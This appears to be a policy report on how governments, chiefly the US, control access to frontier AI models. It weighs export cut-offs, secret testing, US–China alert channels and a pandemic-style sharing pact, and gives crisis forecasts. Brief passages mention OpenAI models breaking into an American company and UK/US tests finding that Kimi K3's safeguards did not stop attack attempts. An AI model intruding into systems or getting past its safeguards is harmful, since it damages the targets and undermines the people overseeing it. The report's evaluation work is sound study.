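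Two other changes make a repeat easier. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the partner lists of Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval, although the White House calls the arrangement voluntary. SC Magazine UK reports that Fable 5 returned in July with checks on users' nationality. If that is right, the next directive could cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans. In June, Washington had a strong reason to settle quickly because American customers had lost the model too. The Australian or South Korean government might wait much longer for a settlement if only its own people were affected.

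### Keeping test results secret

When a WHO team visited Wuhan in early 2021 to study the origins of COVID-19, it asked for the raw data on 174 of the first known patients. Chinese officials provided only a summary, according to one team member. Without the raw data, the team could not check China's conclusions or look for patterns that others had missed.

The classified tests in the US executive order of June 2026 put foreign governments in much the same position. American testing has also grown. In May the Commerce Department's testing body signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Cairo Review reported that the department soon took down its page about the new agreements.

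Suppose tests show that a new model can break into a type of controller that water companies use. American officials can warn American water companies and delay the release. A Danish official sees only that the release is late. She cannot tell whether Danish waterworks are at risk or whether Washington wants a commercial advantage for American firms, and her own testers may spend months making the same discovery.

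RUSI contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to a model, but under published powers and with outside experts taking part. However, developers hesitate to show EU authorities a model voluntarily because those authorities can also fine them. British testers have no such power, which probably helps explain why companies have been willing to work with them.

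Washington could also share classified results with a few allies, as its intelligence agencies already do. That would help Britain and Australia but not Brazil or Kenya, which run much of the same software.

### Mistaking precautions for preparations for war

Governments are quick to see hostile intent when a rival stockpiles. In a report dated 1 May 2020, the US Department of Homeland Security judged that Chinese leaders had hidden the severity of the COVID-19 outbreak in January while China bought more medical supplies abroad and exported fewer. The analysts inferred a deliberate plan from trade figures, but confused officials reacting to an emergency at home would have produced rather similar ones.

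Governments can easily misread each other's intentions over AI because the same ability serves attack and defence. When American officials keep a model to themselves to repair American networks first, a Chinese planner sees a rival strengthening its defences while keeping the best available tool for breaking into other countries' networks. Press reports in early June 2026 claimed that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to find weak points in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review calls this unsurprising, and argues that when American developers insist on both strict safety controls and a decisive lead over China, Beijing will treat safety standards as a possible "instrument of exclusion".

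The US and Chinese governments each describe their own restrictions as protection. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China's draft export controls of October cite hostile groups as the reason for keeping some AI technology at home.

Accidents could do more harm to cooperation if governments owned AI developers. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that powers that distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. In July, OpenAI's models broke into an American company. If they had broken into a Chinese one, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered it. It would have had less reason to believe this if the US government had owned OpenAI, because an attack by a state laboratory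 looks like an attack by the government.

### The case for a single authority

Some forms of state control could make cooperation easier, because a government can only promise what it is able to carry out. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Each could keep the promise because it owned all its bombs and test sites. An American president who promised China a six-month pause in training larger models would have to get several competing companies to comply, and some of them would probably sue.

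A single authority could also guard the weights better and slow down without losing customers to a domestic rival, though critics of a merged national project expect its leaders to use the advantage to race. Smallpox is an encouraging precedent, because concentrating the virus in state hands made it possible to count and inspect the stocks. After the disease was eradicated, countries destroyed their stocks or handed them over. Since the 1980s, only two laboratories, one American and one Soviet (later Russian), have been authorised to hold the virus, and WHO teams inspect both.

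But governments had little reason to race over smallpox stocks, and no paying customers wanted them. A state that took over its developers to win the AI race would be able to make an agreement but have little desire to. The benefits also do not require ownership, since the Commerce Department could use the power it used in June to carry out an international agreement to withdraw a faulty model. For cooperation, who owns the developers seems to matter less than whether the government uses its control to restrain its own side as well as foreigners. On paper, the June directive restrained only foreigners.

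### Cooperation that survived

Cooperation among allies continued through most of 2026. AISI, the British institute, announced in May that it would work more closely with its Australian counterpart. It published a joint statement with Germany on 30 June, the day the American controls on Anthropic's models ended.

The best-known joint effort concerned Kimi K3, the Chinese model that proved much weaker than the best American ones at cyberattacks. Moonshot released it on 16 July, and one week later the British institute and its American counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They measured the gap and also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. They acknowledged that Moonshot's way of hosting the model allowed only some of the usual tests, and that the overall cyber score was less certain than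 those of other models because it rested on a single set of 41 tasks.

This was an easy case for cooperation. The model was Chinese, so neither government had to reveal anything awkward about a company at home. Moonshot had also promised to publish the weights within days, after which testers in any country could check the findings. Oddly, British officials could soon examine a Chinese model freely, though in September they had to ask permission to see an American one.

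Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and have since run several joint tests. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name leaves out the word "safety", as do those of the British institute and the American testing body. The network is useful for comparing measurement methods, because countries can trust each other's results only if they test in the same way. However, it does not oblige any member to share findings or let another member see a model.

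China does not belong to it. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is meant to work with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Chatham House sees the new organization as a rival to American-led efforts, and criticizes both powers for focusing on who may have AI models when the urgent problem is what the models do.

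### The US–China talks

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the talks mostly as a way to steady the whole relationship, somewhat like earlier climate talks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

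Official talks then stopped for more than two years. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them, a decision that Xiao calls significant in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). The first session took place in New York in September as part of trade negotiations. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Days later the two presidents adopted the idea, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

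Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which goes further than the Lima understanding about nuclear weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the agreement rules out launching any major military operation without a human. That is the American account, and neither side has explained how the other could verify compliance.

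Cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety has clear limits. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

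The alert channel is the most useful part of this in an emergency, but also the least developed. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Whichever country uses it first will face South Africa's problem, because the other may respond to a warning with new restrictions. The record of older channels is mixed. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. But a 1972 American–Soviet agreement to avoid collisions and provocations between warships lasted through the rest of the Cold War. It was narrow, naval officers ran it, and they met every year whether or not anything had gone wrong.

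### What the Pandemic Agreement offers

The Indonesian dispute and the scramble for COVID-19 vaccine both taught governments to fix the terms of sharing before an emergency. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which members adopted in May 2025, tries to do this for all pathogens with pandemic potential. It exchanges information for products:

1. Countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of a dangerous pathogen.
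2. Manufacturers that take part in the system can use this material to develop vaccines, treatments and tests.
3. In a pandemic, those manufacturers make a share of their output available to the WHO as they produce it. The target is 20%, of which at least half must be a donation and the rest sold at affordable prices.
4. The WHO distributes these products according to public health risk and need.

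Under the agreement, a manufacturer making 100 million doses a month would send 20 million of them to the WHO that month, at least 10 million for free. COVAX had to look for doses after rich countries had already signed for most of them, but the agreement would give the WHO a claim to its share before anyone placed an order.

Members left the difficult details of the WHO pandemic agreement to an annex, which they planned to negotiate further and expected to consider in May 2026. Negotiators have disagreed, for instance, about whether a company must sign a contract before it downloads a pathogen's genetic sequence. Poorer countries want such contracts because anyone can copy a sequence once it is public, which leaves them with nothing to bargain with. The agreement opens for signature only after members adopt the annex, and it takes effect after 60 countries have ratified it. The United States,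 home to Pfizer and Moderna, left the WHO in January 2026.

### An AI version

A similar exchange for AI would give countries access to defensive tools in return for safety information. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated access guarantees for countries that depend on American models. Combined with the lessons from Indonesia and South Africa, such a guarantee could look like this:

| | Pandemic Agreement | Possible AI agreement |
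|---|---|---|
| What countries share | Samples and genetic sequences | Incident reports, test results, ways round safeguards |
| What they receive | 20% of output in a pandemic | A fixed share of computing capacity for defence |
| Who receives it | Countries, according to need | Hospitals, utilities and cyber agencies named in advance |
| Protection for those who report | None of its own beyond existing health rules | No new restriction on a country because it reported |
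| Testers | Laboratories that meet agreed terms | Government institutes exempt from nationality rules |
| Limits on restrictions | None on export bans by itself | Expiry after 30 days unless renewed with reasons |

The capacity share matters mainly in a shortage. In the earlier example of a priority order, a developer has 100 units of capacity, and a government order for 40 leaves foreign customers with nothing if the developer protects its customers at home. If the developer had to keep 10 units for foreign defenders, a hospital in Lyon would stay connected, and the developer would take those units from domestic customers or its own research. An ordinary contract could not guarantee this, because an American priority order overrides it. The US government would have to give the reserved units a priority rating too, which the Defense Production Act may well allow.

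The exemption for testers and the time limit matter more when the government fears the model. Under these terms, the June directive could still have removed Fable 5 from the market, but British testers and Anthropic's foreign engineers would have kept working on it. The directive would also have lapsed after a month without a new decision. It lasted only 18 days, so the time limit would not have affected it, but a restriction longer than a month would have needed a reason that other members' testers could examine in confidence.

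A simple calculation with made-up numbers illustrates when a country would report an incident. Suppose guaranteed access would be worth 100 to the country in an emergency, and the chance of an emergency in the coming year is 1 in 5. If *h* is the chance that the producer state keeps its promise, the guarantee is worth 20*h*. If reporting does the country 8 units of harm through lost trade and embarrassment, and a country that hides incidents loses the guarantee, it gains from reporting when *h* is above 0.4. Protecting countries that report might halve the harm to 4, and *h* would then only need to be above 0.2. A promise that governments only half believe could therefore still encourage reporting, provided that reporting does them little harm.

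### Where it would break

The most serious weakness is that *h* could be close to zero. In an attack, American hospitals would want the reserved units, and a president would have to explain why a French hospital was using them. Vaccine contracts held up poorly under similar pressure, and no court could overrule a president within hours. A treaty approved by Congress would be harder to ignore, but Trump opposes international rules for AI, and his administration has so far preferred requests and private letters. An agreement without the United States would not include most of the models.

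When a government restricts a model because it is dangerous, sharing access also undermines the purpose of the restriction. Unlike a vaccine, which is harmless whoever receives it, a model that finds flaws for a Korean telecommunications company to repair can find the same flaws for someone who has infiltrated the company. Producer states would insist on choosing which defenders got access, and would narrow it towards close allies just when others needed it most. As a compromise, they could run the model themselves and send foreign defenders only the repairs. That would protect the networks, but the recipients would have to trust the sender, and an intelligence agency might withhold the repair for a flaw that it wanted to use.

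Most countries would also have too little to trade. Indonesia could bargain because it had a virus that the rest of the world needed to study. AI developers hold the most valuable information about AI dangers, and nearly all of them are in the United States and China, so the countries that need access have the least to offer for it. Britain can offer skilled testing. A country without a testing institute can offer records of attacks on its networks, which are useful but rarely unique. Several such countries could pool their records and bargain as a group, as poorer countries have done over the Pandemic Agreement.

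Governments could also get round the time limit by making informal requests. The request to OpenAI in June to hold back GPT-5.6 was not an order, so there was nothing to expire. An agreement would have to cover such requests, but a developer that depends on its government's goodwill has little reason to reveal them. The exemption for testers is easier to monitor, because an institute knows at once when it has lost access. It also has little downside for the producer state beyond the risk of a leak by a few dozen vetted people. Washington has come closer to accepting this exemption than any of the other terms, though its October 2026 move applied only to Britain and was not a binding commitment.

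## Forecasts by type of crisis

Forecasters have asked much more often whether the US government will take over an AI developer than whether it will cut off a developer's foreign customers, which it did in June 2026. Their estimates are a reasonable starting point for takeovers, but recent emergencies in food, medicine and fuel are a better guide to export limits and priority orders.

### Published forecasts

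The most careful estimate comes from a 2025 workshop described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. Six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy met online for three hours. Assuming that an AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035, they estimated the chance that it is "built and acquired via a USG-led project", meaning one led by the US government.

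The average answer was 34%, with the forecasters at 28% and the policy experts at 40%. They were very unsure, with an average 90% range of 11% to 61%.

A project counts as government-led only if the government decides when to start and stop training and also gets the finished model to use as it likes. Neither the June directive nor a law that made companies hand over a copy after training would count. The participants put most of the 34% on voluntary arrangements, with 14% on a government-led consortium of labs and 9% on a single contractor. They gave 4% to a government laboratory, 4% to a company that the government nationalizes partway through and 3% to one that it legally compels.

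The organisers also showed the participants data on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 23% of the AI breakthroughs but 78% of the projects that cost more than 0.1% of GDP. Weighting all the groups of cases equally gave an average of 59%. Neither the data nor the discussion moved the participants far from their first answers, so the 34% mostly reflects what the eleven of them already believed.

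Most other numbers come from websites where people vote or bet. Volunteers gave probabilities for Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, where AGI means AI that matches people at every mental task. On the exchange Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, and PredictMarketCap and Octagon AI track the prices. People bet play money on Manifold, where *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* lists the odds on several related questions. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* follows bets on government shareholdings.

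| Question | Source and date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer of the first AGI belong to a nationalized organisation? | Metaculus, undated, 69 forecasters | 12% |
| Does the US government take "operational control" of any private AI company or project before 2030? | Kalshi, March 2026 | 37% |
| The same question | Kalshi, April 2026 | 40% |
| Is a top US AI lab nationalized by 2030? | Manifold, undated | 42% |
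| Is OpenAI nationalized, or the Defense Production Act applied to it, by mid-2030? | Manifold, undated | 32% |
| Does the US or UK nationalize a frontier lab by 2035? | Manifold, undated | 44% |
| Does the US take a stake in OpenAI before 2027? | Prediction Hunt, June 2026 | 18%, then 64% three days later |

These figures are less reliable than they look. According to Octagon AI, traders had bought only 419 of the Kalshi contracts, which could pay out at most $419. The price fell nine points on 16 April and recovered two days later for no known reason. The Kalshi question is also loosely worded, so a small contractor or a single data-centre project might count. Manifold traders put the chance of a nationalization by 2035 only two points above the chance by 2030, although the later question covers five more years and a second country.

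The bets on OpenAI jumped after President Trump, Senator Sanders and Sam Altman all spoke in favour of public stakes. By early December the government still owned no part of the company.

Court cases are also hard to predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported a 28% market probability that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic would survive in court. Courts have since split over the designation.

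Very few forecasts cover export limits on models. A question in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was about new American export controls in 2025, but it combined chips, cloud access and model weights, so a routine chip rule would have resolved it as yes.

The large surveys of AI researchers mostly ask when AI will reach some milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that answers to such surveys depend substantially on the wording, and that experts have no track record of predicting AGI. Both problems are at least as bad for questions about what a president would do.

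Scenario studies rarely give probabilities. Barnett and Scher give none, though they write that they have seen no credible account of how light regulation of AI could last. RAND has asked people to play the president's senior security advisers in an AI crisis. Two 2025 papers, both titled *Infinite Potential*, describe these exercises. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues cover four runs of a "robot insurgency" scenario, and Predd, Chessen and Smith cover a scenario about the arrival of AGI. In the AGI exercise, the players who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. So the reaction to a sudden jump in AI may depend a good deal on which advisers are involved.

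### Food, fuel and fertiliser

The rates below come from emergencies since 2007 in which many governments faced a shortage at the same time and somebody counted their export restrictions. They exclude controls aimed at one rival, such as American limits on chips for China. Nobody keeps a list of the shortages that governments left alone, so the sample favours emergencies in which they acted, and the rates are probably too high.

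Food prices rose steeply in 2007 and 2008. About a third of the 105 countries in a United Nations review restricted food exports between 2007 and 2010. India and Vietnam limited rice exports, while Thailand, the largest exporter, kept selling. *Export restrictions don't solve scarcity; they redistribute it* (Heerman and Wessel, 2026) cites an estimate that such policies caused roughly 45% of the rise in world rice prices and nearly 30% of the rise in wheat prices.

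The most recent test of government hoarding began on 28 February 2026 with the war between the United States and Iran. The war closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries a fifth of the world's oil and a third of its fertiliser. IICA's *The Hidden Cost of Fertilizer Export Restrictions in Times of Crisis* reports that China restricted exports of virtually all fertilisers from 14 March, two weeks into the war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, China had waited five months.

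*Toward Active Custodianship of the WTO* (Evenett, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 governments had put up export barriers by early April. Several acted within days of each other, and some privately told producers to stop shipments without ever announcing it. *Chokepoint* (Angeles and Sancho, 2026) counts 48 barriers by 18 governments as of 18 June, a quarter of them by India. Heerman and Wessel count fewer, 26 restrictions by 13 countries, because they include only those on energy and farm goods that they could link to the war.

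Restrictions continued after a June truce broke down. In July China banned exports of helium, which chip factories need, and Russia stopped diesel exports (South China Morning Post, *Russia's diesel export ban deals new shock to strained energy market*, 2026). China eased its curbs on fuel exports that month but kept them tight (Ma, *As Iran war drags on, China keeps tight grip on fuel exports*, 2026). In mid-September the strait was still closed, but nitrogen fertiliser prices had fallen back towards their pre-war level (IFPRI, *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait*, 2026).

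| Emergency | Goods | Governments that restricted exports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food crisis, 2007–2010 | Staple foods | About 33 of 105 reviewed | 31% |
| Pandemic, spring 2020 | Masks and other supplies | 80 of about 195 | 41% |
| Pandemic, 2021 | Vaccine | 2 of 13 producers, with the EU as one | 15% |
| Iran war, to June 2026 | Mainly fuel, fertiliser and food | 18 of about 195 | 9% |

The 9% is partly good news. Governments adopted almost twice as many subsidies as export barriers in 2026, and Bloomberg's *Tallying the Trade Policy Reactions to Iran War* (2026) reported more effort to boost imports than to hoard. But Evenett and colleagues, using the same database a week earlier, found that only a few governments had made it easier to import energy or fertiliser.

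Governments were also able to release 400 million barrels of oil from emergency reserves instead of hoarding fuel. The only comparable reserve of compute is what developers use for research. Most of the 195 governments had no spare fuel to withhold. For frontier AI, the relevant governments are the United States and China. In 2026, one of them restricted foreign access to models and the other proposed new limits on exporting them.

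### Priority orders and seizures

The United States issues priority orders under the Defense Production Act every day, so the relevant rate for a crisis is how often it does so in sudden civilian shortages. It used the Act in three of four prominent cases since 2000. In 2001 it ordered gas companies to keep supplying a Californian utility that was close to bankruptcy, and it used the Act again in the pandemic and in the baby formula shortage of 2022. In the chip shortage of 2021, officials only threatened to use the Act, to get information from companies. The true rate may be lower, because people remember the shortages in which the government acted.

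Governments have taken over companies more rarely, and mostly because the company was failing or had a foreign owner they distrusted. The United States took over AIG in a 2008 rescue and acquired about 60% of General Motors a year later. Germany took control of the German subsidiary of Russia's Gazprom in April 2022, and by the end of that year it owned nearly all of Uniper, a gas importer that could not survive the loss of Russian supplies. In April 2025 the British Parliament passed a law in one day that let ministers direct British Steel, whose Chinese owner was about to close its furnaces. Spain was an exception in March 2020, when it put financially healthy private hospitals under the orders of its health authorities for a few months.

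None of these governments seized a healthy, domestically owned technology company. The British case shows how fast a parliament can create the power to do so.

### Five crises

The table gives this reference's own judgement of what the US government would do if each crisis happened before Donald Trump's term is due to end in January 2029. Someone else could reasonably look at the same evidence and differ by 10 or 15 percentage points. "Foreign access" is the chance that the government limits foreigners' use of at least one current frontier model within 90 days, by order or by request. "Priority order" is the chance that it issues a formal order to a frontier developer under the Defense Production Act within 90 days, assuming the Act is in force. "Takeover" is the chance that within a year it owns most of a frontier developer or has legal power to run it.

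| Crisis | Likely first step | Speed | Who loses access first | Foreign access | Priority order | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War with China | Export restriction | Hours to days | Customers in neutral countries | 75–95% | 45–75% | 5–15% |
| Severe AI-enabled cyber or biological incident | Private letter or request to the developer | Hours to days | Foreigners outside an approved list | 60–85% | 15–35% | 1–4% |
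| Sudden capability jump | Request to delay the release | Weeks | Everyone outside an approved list | 50–80% | 5–15% | 3–10% |
| Compute shortage | Limits on chip exports | Weeks to months | Foreign chip buyers | 20–45% | 20–45% | Under 2% |
| A developer's financial failure | Loan or arranged sale | Days to weeks | Users of loss-making services | 5–20% | 5–15% | 10–25% |

A war with a weaker country may change little. The bombing of Iran began the day after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, and the government still did not order the company to serve it. A war with China would be different, because both sides would use AI heavily and fighting around Taiwan could stop the supply of chips. The main American developers already refuse customers in China, so an export restriction would first affect people in countries that Washington suspected of passing on access. Businesses in allied countries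 would then lose capacity to the armed forces. A takeover could follow if a developer refused military work, or if data centres came under attack and their private owners could not protect them. It would probably not happen immediately, since Wilson took over the railways only eight months after the United States entered the First World War.

The June directive is the obvious precedent for a cyber or biological incident, though it followed a reported flaw in a model's safeguards, not an attack. Restrictions could extend much further if people had died. European officials might move more slowly. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a scenario in which criminals exploit a fictional model that a government had backed. Participants struggled to decide when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis, and acting against the developer meant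 admitting a failure of governance. The government then lost its leverage when a rival model with downloadable weights appeared. A second attack, or proof that the developer had hidden the first, would push Washington towards compulsory testing of every model or a government team inside the company. Priority orders would matter more if hospitals and utilities were competing for the same capacity.

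A jump in capability is the crisis officials are most likely to notice late. Participants in the 2025 workshop said the government might not start its own project in time for this reason, since a tenfold speed-up in research has no dramatic moment to attract attention. The developer would probably consult officials first, and they would ask it to hold back the release, as they did with GPT-5.6. Americans outside the approved list would lose access along with foreigners. The next step, probably a consortium under government direction, would become much more likely if intelligence reports put a Chinese developer only months behind. The workshop's combined estimate of 7% for nationalization and legal compulsion falls inside the 3–10% range for a takeover, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

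In a compute shortage, the US government would probably act on chips before models, with about a 70–90% chance that it would tighten chip exports in some way. It already has a rule that ties chip sales to China to American supply, and it could extend that rule to more countries. It could plausibly follow South Korea, which responded to the fuel shortage by capping exports at the previous year's level instead of banning them. Foreign users of models would be affected mainly by their developer's own rationing, since American firms would complain to Congress if they had to wait. jhallard expects reassigning existing data centres to another developer to take weeks, and redirecting chip orders to take months or years. A government that needed capacity at once would therefore have to take it from existing customers, which it would probably do only if the armed forces or hospitals lacked the compute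 they needed.

When a developer fails, the government usually looks for a private buyer first. Google, Amazon or Microsoft could buy the company and keep its models running, perhaps with a government loan that gives the Treasury some shares in return. There is perhaps a 40–70% chance that the government would provide money or take shares. A full government takeover would become likely only if several developers failed together, if the best offer came from abroad, or if the Pentagon depended on the model and no American buyer wanted it. Foreign customers would face little risk at first, though a new owner might close services that lose money.

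These ranges are well below the prices on Kalshi and Manifold. Even if all five crises happened, the chance of at least one takeover would be about a third, using the middle of each takeover range and treating the crises as independent. An overall chance of 40% before 2030 therefore seems too high unless "operational control" includes much milder steps.

### The case against these estimates

The table rests on very few precedents. Washington has cut foreigners off from a frontier model by formal order only once, and only two countries could do it. The ranges should therefore be wide, though not higher or lower, and a single new case should shift the estimates a lot. If the United States left foreign customers connected during a serious AI-enabled attack, the estimate for foreign access in that row should fall by about 15 points.

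The present administration is also unusual in that it prefers private letters to published rules and was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it acted. For a crisis after January 2029, the foreign-access ranges for an incident and a capability jump should probably be about 10 points lower. A larger cut would be hard to justify, since the Biden administration also tried to control exports of model weights and kept American vaccine priorities in place in 2021. The takeover range for a failing developer might not change, because politicians in both parties like government stakes in companies.

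Companies may also comply before the government orders them to. The Cairo Review cites reports that AI executives now think officials expect early access to new models and constant consultation before a launch. Early compliance does not lower the foreign-access estimates, because they already include requests. If they counted only formal orders, the range for a capability jump would be about 25 points lower and the range for an incident about 15 points lower. The priority-order estimates already allow for early compliance, without which the range for a war would be nearer 60–85%. Early compliance also makes takeovers less likely, but it makes hoarding harder to see.

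### Signs to watch

Some developments would change these estimates before any crisis arrives:

- A long lapse of the priority power after 11 December would cut the priority-order estimates by at least half, although Congress could restore it quickly in an emergency.
- If the Remote Access Security Act became law, the foreign-access estimate for a compute shortage would rise by perhaps 10 points.
- If a court ruled that using a model is not an export, the foreign-access estimates would fall by 5 to 10 points. The effect would be small because officials could still ask developers informally.
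- Reliable nationality checks at all the main developers would raise the estimates, since a cut-off would then spare Americans.
- Publication of the secret framework for new models, with time limits and a list of approved partners, would lower them a little.
- A state shareholding in a frontier developer would raise the takeover estimate for a failure by about 5 points.
- A clear narrowing of the gap between open-weight and closed models in cyber operations would lower the estimates for everything except a war and a compute shortage, since a cut-off would then prevent less.

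Access treaties could matter more than any of these. New Zealand and Singapore signed one for essential goods after the Strait of Hormuz closed. Heerman and Wessel explain that each promises the other not to use the WTO exception that allows export bans in a shortage. They think such promises hold best between countries that already have close security ties, and only if breaking them has serious consequences. In a compute shortage, a similar treaty between the United States and Britain covering AI models might make a cut-off for British users 10 to 15 percentage points less likely. It would help less after an attack, because officials would be worried about what the model can do. Evenett and colleagues propose milder rules that governments could adopt without a treaty. Governments would announce a restriction on the day it starts, limit it to six months at first, and cut exports by no more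 than half. The June directive would have met only the time limit, and only because the government lifted it after 18 days.
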